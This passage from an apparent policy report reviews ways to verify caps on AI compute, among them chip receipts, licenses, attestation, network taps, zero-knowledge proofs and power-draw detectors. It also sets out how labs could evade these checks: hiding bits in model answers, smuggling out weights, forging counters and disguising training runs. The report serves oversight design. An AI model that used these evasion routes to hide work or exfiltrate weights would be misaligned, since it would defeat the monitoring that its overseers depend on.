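Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days. The firmware then hashes the piece of the weights in memory and stores the hash where the owner can't change it. The owner saves that piece, along with a transcript of the training run that includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

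Inspectors later choose chips at random from a directory of who owns each one. They check a chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, read the hashes and ask for the matching transcript. They then rerun short segments of the training to test whether the transcript is genuine. They do this on a cluster that both sides trust and has no outside connection, so they never see the raw data.

Suppose a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100s secretly uses 314 of them for a year, which is enough for a run of about 10²⁵ operations. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of having saved one in the past 30 days. A random inspection therefore finds evidence of the run with probability

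$$\frac{314}{100{,}000} \times 0.95 \approx 0.00298$$

and the number of inspections needed for a 90% chance of catching it is

$$\frac{\ln(1-0.9)}{\ln(1-0.00298)} \approx 771$$

That is about 63 a month. A run about 13 times larger would occupy about 4,000 chips, and 60 inspections a year would be enough to catch it. Shavit also considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in that world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

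The hardest unsolved part is checking the transcript. Researchers have fooled earlier methods, and a cheating lab could use even more compute to produce a fake transcript than it used for the real run. Shavit suggests that labs commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights the snapshots will capture, but he leaves a provably secure method to future work.

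Shavit's calculation also assumes one large illegal run, but labs can exceed an aggregate cap through thousands of small runs that are each legal. Random snapshots could still help enforce a share cap. If 15% of a lab's snapshots come from capabilities research, its chips spent about 15% of their time on it. A random sample of 1,000 snapshots would measure that share to within about two percentage points, as long as the inspectors could tell what each job was for.

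### A processor that signs receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second, simpler processor to each AI chip or group of chips. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world, in an enclosure that protects it and the chip from tampering. It would sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording what data went in, what came out and how much computing it took. Other guarantee processors could then combine the receipts to support a broader claim, such as that a lab used fewer than a certain number of operations to train a model, without revealing the exact number.

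Adding up the receipts can count the same work twice, because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose Chip 1 does 5 units of work and sends the result to Chip 2, which does 3 units and sends its result back. Meanwhile, Chip 1 has done 2 more units, bringing its own total to 7 and the true total for both chips to 10. If each receipt carried only a running total, Chip 2's receipt would show 8, and Chip 1 would add its own 7 to get 15, counting its first 5 units twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by listing each chip's work separately. Chip 2's receipt would show 5 for Chip 1 and 3 for Chip 2, and Chip 1 would replace the 5 with 7 to get the correct total of 10. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

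A lab could also reset the count by disguising the results of one run as outside data for the next. Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or having the system hold the data back for months.

A cap on total chip-hours doesn't require this tracing. Each chip only has to report once how long it ran, and a meter could record that without seeing any code or data. A share cap requires much more, because the processor has to identify what the chip is doing. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes impossible. For example, a chip that searches for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

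### Compute accounting

Receipts show what a chip did, but a lab could withhold some of them. Petrie and colleagues would prevent this with compute accounting, an idea they credit to Baker. The receipts, including those for idle time, must add up to the total computation the chips could have done.

Suppose Lab A used its 30 million chip-hours at three sites but withheld receipts for 2 million at the third (hours in millions, for one quarter):

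| Site | Chips | Capacity | Receipts for work | Receipts for idle time | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 15.33 | 14.00 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10.95 | 10.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 6.57 | 4.00 | 0.57 | 2.00 |
| Total | 15,000 | 32.85 | 28.00 | 2.85 | 2.00 |

The verifier would count the unexplained hours as use, as the Acid Rain Program does with missing data, and the lab's total would still be 30 million. The accounts should be in hours, because chips rarely reach their peak speed. If the receipts counted operations and the chips ran at 40% of their peak, 60% of the theoretical capacity would be unexplained even at an honest lab, and a dishonest lab could hide a lot of work in that gap. The method covers only chips that the verifier knows about, so it depends on chip tracking, which a later section covers.

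The labs could then combine their receipts using the Pedersen commitments from the Boston section. At each site, a guarantee processor would check that it had receipts covering the whole quarter for every registered chip, add up the working hours and sign a commitment to the sum. If Lab A submits all its receipts, anyone can multiply its three commitments:

$$g^{14}h^{r_1} \times g^{10}h^{r_2} \times g^{6}h^{r_3} = g^{30}h^{r_1+r_2+r_3}$$

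Multiplying the results for all five labs gives a commitment to 95 million, and a range proof shows the total is no more than 100 million. Nobody outside Lab A learns its total, the split between its sites or what the chips were doing. This calculation would accept only figures signed by a guarantee processor, whereas Boston's employers could type in any figure they liked. Each receipt could also name the lab using the chip, so that a lab and its cloud provider couldn't both count the same rented hour, or both leave it out.

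### Licenses that run out

Receipts reveal a violation after it has happened, but a license could prevent one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses as keys that unlock a set amount of work. When a license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its operator gets another.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that existing chips could receive as a firmware update. The regulator signs a small license file that names one chip and contains a license number and an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ ticks of the chip's clock. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the license names it, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before. It then stores the license number and counts down the allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks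 for a new license.

At an assumed 2 billion ticks a second, each license would last 5.8 days. A cap of 100 million chip-hours is 7.2 × 10²⁰ ticks, or 720,000 licenses. If the regulator issued at most that many licenses for a quarter, the licensed chips could not exceed the cap, and no lab would have to report its use. Lab A's quota of 32 million chip-hours would be 230,400 licenses, or about 15 per chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also combines usage quotas with chip licensing, although its main aim is to stop very large training runs.

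The regulator would learn how much each lab was allowed to run, but not what it ran. Labs could, however, save licenses from a quiet quarter and exceed the cap in a later one. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after seeing evidence that a chip has used its old ones. The chip's tamper-resistant memory may also have room to record only tens or hundreds of licenses, and each of Lab A's chips would use about 60 a year. Bigger licenses would solve this, but regulators would then have to wait longer for chips to stop in an emergency. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

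Licenses need stronger physical protection than receipts. A state that plans to break an agreement openly won't care if inspectors find signs of tampering, so Petrie and Aarne would have the enclosure permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would disable an essential function unless it found a valid license. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

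### What current chips can attest

Nvidia already sells chips that support attestation, a feature designed to let customers run private work on someone else's computers. Much of the system is secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100 from experiments, patents and public documents.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, where only a small security processor can read it. At startup, the chip checks that Nvidia has signed the firmware before running it. The security processor then produces a report on the chip's state and signs it with an attestation key derived from the chip's built-in identity. A chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia, so a verifier can confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip.

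Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that the report should include both the software hashes and a random number the verifier has just sent, so that the operator can't replay an old report. The server's main processor also needs its own attestation, according to the paper, because it controls the work that reaches the AI chip.

Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their system did not yet support attestation for several working together. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation supports this and, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), also encrypts the links between GPUs. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify that the GPUs are in the protected mode, but not which software manages the links or how the switches route data between chips.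 A verifier therefore can't yet rely on attestation alone to establish how the chips in a cluster are connected.

Attestation shows that a genuine chip had loaded certain software when it signed the report, but not how many hours the chip ran that quarter. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run approved software in one protected environment and start a second one that the first can't detect. If an operator hid 1% of the work of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days, enough to break one proposed treaty's strict limit on a single training run. Hiding 1% of the five labs' use would not break an aggregate cap, because it amounts to less than 1 million chip-hours and the labs are 5 million below the cap.

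A lab could have every chip attest that it had loaded software that logs the chip's use. But the attestation might not cover every setting that affects the software, and an attacker could alter the software after it started. The H100 has counters that track its activity but no sealed log, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the server can reset or forge the counters. The paper also tests timed puzzles that could reveal whether a chip is busy. The next section covers other methods that avoid trusting the chip.

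### What exists and what would take years

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ratings most relevant to an aggregate cap:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Near-term | Registries of chips, attestation built on existing commercial systems |
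| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip, receipts from guarantee processors, licenses enforced by hardware, attestation that could withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are therefore among the least developed. Ansari quotes an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for guarantee processors built into new chips, mostly because labs would keep using their old chips. A cap starting in 2027 would have to begin without them. Retrofits could arrive sooner. For example, labs could replace each server's network card with one that also acts as a guarantee processor. Petrie thought in 2024 that chipmakers could develop a fairly robust version of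 the licensing firmware in six months, but firmware relies on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

That protection has a poor record. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure areas in Intel and AMD processors, sometimes by exploiting features that make the processors faster and sometimes by disturbing their power supply. Monfared and colleagues also cite a practical, low-cost attack on Nvidia's system. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package. That omission is reasonable when the chip is in a guarded cloud data center, but under a cap the lab that owns the chips may be the attacker.

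Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. A state's laboratories could probably defeat the security of any single chip, but opening thousands of chips would be slow and would leave traces. An aggregate cap strengthens this argument. To hide 5 million chip-hours in a quarter, Lab A would have to tamper with about 2,300 of its 15,000 chips. If inspectors opened 20 chips at random and could recognize tampering, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

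A software flaw is more dangerous, because a lab could exploit it on every chip at once without leaving physical marks. Attestation reports identify the firmware version, so the verifier could reject receipts from chips with a known flaw, but it couldn't detect a flaw that only the lab knew about. Theft of the chipmaker's key would be even worse. Gloria Z warns that someone able to certify attestation keys could produce valid reports without having a chip.

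### Trusting a rival's chip

This is especially a problem between states, because Nvidia, which supplies the keys on its chips, is an American company. China might worry that Nvidia would help the US government forge receipts for American labs. It might also worry that the same hardware in Chinese data centers contained a hidden way to copy data or shut the chips down. The United States would have similar worries about Chinese chips. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chipmakers based in one country.

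Petrie and Aarne reply that only the guarantee processor has to be trustworthy, and it can be much simpler than the AI chip. Its designers could publish the whole design without revealing Nvidia's trade secrets, and each side could search it for weaknesses. Each side could also scan randomly chosen finished processors to check whether they match the design. Shavit reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have already agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware.

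An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, and a scan could miss a very small change. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest using processors from several manufacturers and comparing their outputs. If Chinese and American processors each had to sign every receipt, neither country could forge one by itself. But either country could block a rival's receipts by refusing to sign, and a second processor with access to the lab's data could also leak it. A cap on total chip-hours would carry much less risk of a leak, because the two processors would need access only to a clock.

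Licenses raise a stronger objection because whoever issues them can turn off another country's computers. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown for this reason, even if engineers can make it work. Requiring several governments to sign each license would stop one country from cutting off another by signing alone, though it might give each a veto. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could instead use chips that only verify, with no built-in way to shut them down. A state could then break the cap, but the others would find out when its receipts exceeded its quota or stopped arriving.

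## Checking a data center from its network and power lines

If the United States and China can't agree on a chip that both trust, a verifier can check a data center without relying on its chips. Several designs from 2026 record the network traffic, which carries prompts and answers, or measure the electric current, since every calculation uses electricity. Operators could add the equipment to existing data centers, so a cap would not have to wait years for new chips.

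### One request, from the cable to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such system in detail. It assumes the hardest case, in which the lab and its government may be cheating together and the verifier may be a rival state that wants to steal the lab's models.

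Suppose one of Lab A's customers asks a model to translate a contract. The request reaches a group of a few hundred chips, called a pod, over a cable fitted with a recording device called a network tap. The tap can't distinguish the contract from other traffic. It hashes the data in small groups of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. It does the same with the answer, which leaves over the same cable. The lab keeps the original data and writes a manifest listing what each stretch of hashes represents.

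The lab has to be sure that the tap sends nothing except hashes. A passive splitter, which can be just two optical fibers fused together, gives the lab a copy of everything the tap sends. The lab compares this copy with hashes of its own data. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses, so the lab converts the signal to electricity and back into light before forwarding it. A second splitter lets the tap check that the lab forwarded the hashes unchanged.

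The lab could also hide messages, for example in the parts of a network packet that computers normally fill with arbitrary numbers. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed overwrites these with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the lab picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the gateway would write 1101.

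Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including those for the translated contract. The lab must then send the original data to a guarded room inside its own data center. The room contains three small clusters, one trusted by the lab, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and the clusters have no other connection to the outside. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared model on the request. If all three get the recorded answer, the room releases a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes that passed, so the verifier never sees the contract or the model.

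Even the verifier's own cluster may need AI chips that the verifier doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes having a much simpler processor send such a chip the request but withhold the recorded answer, so that a compromised chip can't fake a match.

A lab fails the check outright if it can't produce data that match a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the lab may have lied about the model or logged a software setting incorrectly. If the clusters' results differ, the room releases nothing and the parties investigate. A verifier could deliberately cause such mismatches to leak information one bit at a time, so the parties would have to limit how many faults they tolerate. Cankaya leaves open how investigators would tell cheating from a malfunction, which is a serious gap because a lab that is caught will probably blame a malfunction.

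If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. During training, chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world, so taps on the links between chips might be limited to recording random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on verification, is testing whether passive splitters can handle these faster links.

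Nobody appears to have built the whole gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single typical link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other teams have built hardware that performs similar tasks at 100 gigabits a second.

### Hiding results in ordinary answers

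A lab could run undeclared work inside a monitored pod, but it would need to get the results out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes to limit this by measuring how well declared work predicts the data that leave. A device controlled by the verifier records commitments to all the traffic, and the verifier challenges the lab to explain randomly chosen outputs. The lab can recompute the outputs in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can recompute them in an enclosure that the lab controls, or the lab can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

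Information theory provides a way to measure what remains unexplained. Suppose the recomputation gives each token of an answer the probability p_t of being the token that the lab sent. The unexplained information is

$$B = -\sum_t \log_2 p_t$$

bits. A token that the recomputation predicts with 99% probability adds about 0.014 bits, and one that it predicts with 50% probability adds a full bit. The probability of the whole answer is 2^(−B). At most 2^B different answers can be at least that likely, because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. By choosing among those answers, the lab could send at most B bits.

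Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, which can occasionally change a token and makes this harder. If the verifier tolerates such changes, the lab can disguise signals as rounding differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem to stop thieves from smuggling out a model in its answers. According to Cankaya and colleagues, its checks on one open model cut the capacity for hidden signals to less than 0.5% of the maximum of about 17 bits per token, or roughly 0.1 bits.

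That is still a lot of data at the scale of a large cluster. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second}$$

At that rate, a lab could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With Lab A's 15,000 chips, it would take about a month. The lab could instead leave the hidden model in place and serve it to customers, but then the sampled answers wouldn't match the declared model.

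The lab can remove most of this slack by recording everything that affects the rounding, including the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, though the software is slow. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that gives identical results no matter how the requests are grouped, with little loss of speed.

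Even a perfect rerun wouldn't stop a lab from sending very short messages, for example by faking a hardware failure and using the point at which an answer breaks off as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day this way. That is far too little to send a model, but a lab could use it to report which of several hundred experiments had worked, which might be all that secret capabilities research needs. Network taps therefore limit what a lab can gain from hidden work better than they limit how many chip-hours it uses. To count the hours, the verifier would also need compute accounting, based on the declared jobs instead of receipts from the chips.

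### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of a guarded room

The lab could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its declared model produced an answer, without letting any of the verifier's machines handle the data. But *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that such proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and proposes a check based on sampling that requires less computation.

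Sampling also makes full proofs more practical. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take about 714 hours on one chip, or about a day on 30. Frontier models are much larger, but Lab A has 15,000 chips and could use far more than 30. A harder problem is that these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions. The proof may not reproduce the original answer exactly, which again leaves room for hidden messages.

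Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose proofs for training as well. Before a run, the lab commits to a private description of the model and how it will train it. During the run, devices observe the traffic between servers, and the lab commits to intermediate results in a hash tree. The lab then produces three types of proof:

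- A genesis proof covers the starting point of the run.
- Step proofs show that the lab carried out training steps as described, including the chips' actual rounding.
- Attestations show that the run has kept to an agreed rule throughout, such as a limit on compute.

Under an aggregate cap, each lab could use the third type to prove that a committed counter includes all the work in its declared runs. The labs could then add up the counters without revealing them, as described in the Boston section. They would have to agree on whether the compute used for the proofs counts toward the cap. Peigné and colleagues expect the proofs to add less than 10% to the compute used for training, but at 5%, a lab that used 20 million chip-hours for training would need another million for the proofs.

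They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, compared with six to ten for new verification chips. The design still has 13 unsolved research and engineering problems, so a cap that starts in 2027 can't rely on it. It also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It doesn't cover DeepSeek's latest model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, and reinforcement learning would need different proofs. A proof about a declared run also can't rule out a second, undeclared one.

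### Showing that a site is not training

A verifier may only need to establish that a data center isn't training a frontier model, not exactly what the site is doing. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes to test this by breaking the site's work into small independent pieces. The lab would freeze its model and software, and would then have to show that it could reproduce any randomly chosen output from those files, a small input and limited computing.

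Serving customers passes the test easily, because each answer depends only on the frozen model and the customer's conversation. A million-token conversation takes up only about two megabytes. Training fails because each step builds on what the model learned in earlier steps. To reproduce a late step, the lab would have to either repeat all the training since the freeze, which would take too much computing, or load the partly trained model as an input. For a trillion-parameter model, that input would be at least ten terabytes, about five million times as large as the long conversation. The paper argues that no training method could get around this at frontier scale, even one designed for the purpose. The verifier checks only the size of the inputs, the amount of computing and whether the outputs match, so the lab could do the recomputation on its own machines.

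Other designs slow training down rather than detect it. During ordinary training, chips in different pods must exchange enormous updates, while serving a model mostly requires sending text. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting each pod's connection to a speed that is fast enough for text but too slow for frontier training. It also proposes sending each request to a random pod, so that a lab couldn't easily coordinate training across pods. The design needs no recomputation. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to protect its models from theft.

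A lab could respond with training methods that communicate less often. The verifier could then require regular memory wipes, so that updates can't build up inside a pod. To prove a wipe, the lab fills the memory with random data from the verifier and quickly answers questions about randomly chosen parts of it. A machine that has kept anything else won't have room for all the random data. An early test by Amodo reportedly took about a day to wipe one rack of chips and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Cankaya expects wiping a pod to take tens of minutes for fast memory and hours for built-in disks, so removing the disks would make wipes faster.

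Critics doubt that checks on inference can slow training enough. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would trust this approach only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the computation.
- The lab wipes its memory every few minutes.
- Recomputation leaves less than 0.01% of the outgoing capacity for hidden messages.

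The author knew of no prototype that met any of these requirements. Amodo's wipe was hundreds of times too slow. Rinberg and colleagues left 0.5% unexplained, which is about 50 times too high if the two percentages measure the same thing. Exact reruns could close that gap.

The strongest argument in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, and software scores the attempts and updates the model. Most of the computing can go into generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference. A developer could generate attempts on the 95% of its chips that are under verification and update the model on a hidden 5%, and every job at the verified site would still match what the developer declared.

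Compartmentalization can show that a site isn't training a model, but not that nobody elsewhere is training on the site's outputs. The verifier could make it hard to load the updated model by wiping memory or limiting incoming data, or could allow only approved models. A cap on total chip-hours is less vulnerable, since the chip-hours used to produce the outputs count toward it whatever the lab does with them. If Lab A used 5% of its 30 million chip-hours for hidden updates, only 1.5 million would be missing from the total.

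### Reading the power cable

Power meters seem like a natural way to find missing work, but they measure the amount of computing poorly. The energy an operation needs depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, and the lab controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a lab could hide. If each declared operation costs between r_low and r_high, the lab can run its N declared operations at the low cost and spend the difference on hidden work:

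$$\text{hidden operations} \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,N + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and ΔE_0 is the uncertainty in the energy used by cooling and other overhead. Suppose a lab declares 100 operations that could each use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. It runs them using 100 units in total, but the verifier must accept a reading of up to 150. If hidden operations use 0.5 units each, the lab can run another 100 within that limit, as long as its chips have time for them.

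They found from measurements on A100 chips that a power reading alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. This upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule designed to cheat could still hide at least 41%. Rerunning the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions, lowered the upper bound to 5.9%. That still may not be enough for an aggregate cap. If the five labs' chips could supply about 102 million chip-hours at full speed, 5.9% is about 6 million, which is more than the 5 million of headroom.

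Power readings are better for telling what kind of work a chip is doing. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that a lab made no effort to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises, which made the amount of work vary widely between training steps, hid up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the software caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result, so a lab using it would also have more chip-hours to hide. Other machines with a similar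 rhythm could cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector on data from a real chip, an Nvidia H200 that Amodo had fitted with sensors. A coil clamped around the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector learned the patterns of the declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating tokens), without any examples of model training, and flagged any five-second window that looked different.

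The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when at least three of five successive windows looked wrong. The monitor found all 188 training episodes hidden between stretches of inference. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms during the half hour of inference, but that is too short a test to rule out a rate of several an hour.

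One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,700 an hour across Lab A's 15,000 chips. A verifier enforcing a ban on all training couldn't investigate that many. Small violations matter less under a cap. To hide 5 million chip-hours in a quarter, Lab A would have to run undeclared work on its chips for an average of about 15% of the time. In the experiment, false alarms took up far less than 1% of the time, so the verifier could add up how long the alarms lasted and ignore the brief ones.

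The detector needs an accurate recording of honest work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so a verifier would quickly notice the mistake. Training hidden in the recording can be harder to notice. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed every window of the hardest disguise to detect, without raising more alarms on honest work. Testing it with obvious training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the detector still flagged over 99% of that. Inspectors would have to make sure that the lab isn't training during the recording, and later test the detector with hidden work that closely resembles declared work. Warhead inspectors similarly have to show that their template is genuine.

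An experiment on one chip running a small model is enough to show that the current carries useful information and that a detector can work without examples of cheating. It can't establish an error rate for a data center where one meter covers many chips and the lab serves dozens of models. The disguises tested also didn't adapt to the detector, as a determined lab's would. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a detector trained on labeled examples was 97% accurate in ordinary conditions, but according to Kimpson it caught one disguise as little as 48% of the time. An additional test raised that to at least 98%. Kimpson's experiment did not include that disguise.

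### Counting deployment

Inference checks are particularly useful for a cap on deployment, because they already examine the work that the cap would limit. The parties first have to choose what to count:

| Unit | How a verifier could count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Add up the tokens in the manifest and recompute a sample of the answers | A token from a large model takes far more computing than one from a small model |
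| Running copies | Ask pods at random to prove that they hold the declared model in memory | One copy can serve many users at once |
| Chip-hours of inference | Measure the computing that sampled requests need and scale up | The result depends on how efficiently the lab groups requests |

At 2,000 tokens a second, one chip-hour produces 7.2 million tokens, so a cap of 100 million chip-hours corresponds to 720 trillion tokens. If the labs switched to a model that ran twice as fast, they could produce twice as many tokens under the chip-hour cap, but under a token cap they would only need half the chips to reach the limit. A token cap therefore seems better for limiting how much work AI does in the economy, while a chip-hour cap is better for limiting computing. A cap on copies would suit parties who fear that many AI agents might act together, but they would need to count the agents that each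 copy runs.

A lab would want to understate any of these numbers. With network taps, it can't leave an answer out of the manifest, because the taps hash every byte that leaves the pod. When the verifier picks a stretch of hashes, the lab has to explain all of it. The taps must surround each pod, not only the building. Otherwise a lab's AI agents could write billions of tokens for one another without any crossing a tap.

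If the rule sets a minimum for serving customers, such as the 70% floor from the first section, the lab would instead want to overstate its inference. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A lab could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or serve a model whose answers it can predict with little computing, without running the model. It could also submit code that includes useless calculations and then skip them, which they consider the hardest trick to prevent. Recomputation would then confirm the answers but overstate how much computing the lab did to produce them.

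Recomputation also requires the lab to store customers' conversations, or at least be able to reproduce them, which conflicts with zero-data-retention agreements. If the parties exempt customers with such agreements, they should limit the exempt share, because a lab could hide undeclared work under the exemption.

### Are totals enough?

Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every run of a model, because totals alone are not enough to detect covert AI development or deployment. A state could stay under a cap on chip-hours while running a banned model or using an approved one for a cyberattack.

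This objection is correct for the rules Cankaya has in mind, such as lists of approved models and forbidden uses, because no total can show whether a lab has followed them. But a verifier can often check an aggregate cap without examining any customer's request. Detailed records also don't remove the need for totals. A verifier could confirm every sampled answer and still miss a secret experiment whose result fits in a few bits, unless it also checks that the declared jobs account for the chips' time.

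It makes sense to start with totals because the parties could do so sooner and reveal less. Totals also limit the damage from violations that the verifier can't identify. In the accounting example from the previous section, a secret project at Lab A's three sites could have used at most the 2 million unexplained chip-hours. The parties could then add taps and recomputation at the largest sites, where a hidden project could do the most harm, and extend them as the equipment proves reliable. If they fear one particular kind of model more than AI progress in general, they should start with the detailed records instead, since even 2 million chip-hours might be enough to build it.

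## Measuring the total from outside: CFC-11 and the ozone treaty

Network taps and power meters work only at data centers that a verifier knows about. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, has a check that also covers hidden factories, because their gases end up in the same air as everyone else's. Scientists can estimate how much of a chemical the world emits without seeing any company's records, then compare the estimate with what governments report. In 2018 this comparison exposed a large violation that had already lasted about five years. Scientists could trace only part of the extra gas to a particular region.

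### What states report

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* gives each state nine months after the end of a year to report how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. States also report how much they destroyed and how much they used as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. The treaty limits two quantities that follow from these figures:

$$\text{production} = \text{amount made} - \text{destroyed} - \text{feedstock}$$

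$$\text{consumption} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}$$

A state can mark its data as confidential, which matters when it has only one producer, because the national figure would reveal that company's output. *Decision I/11* requires the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, to combine confidential figures with other states' data before publishing them, and to publish a world total for each chemical. Another state can see the confidential figures if it promises in writing to keep them secret. AI labs might accept having their figures published as part of a combined total, but would probably resist letting other states see the individual figures.

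The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that 197 of 198 parties reported for 2024. Trade data provide a partial cross-check on these reports, because one state's exports are another's imports. Exporters named the destination for 99% of their exports by weight, but importers named the source for only 72% of their imports. Reported exports also exceeded reported imports by about 36,000 tons, or 5.9%.

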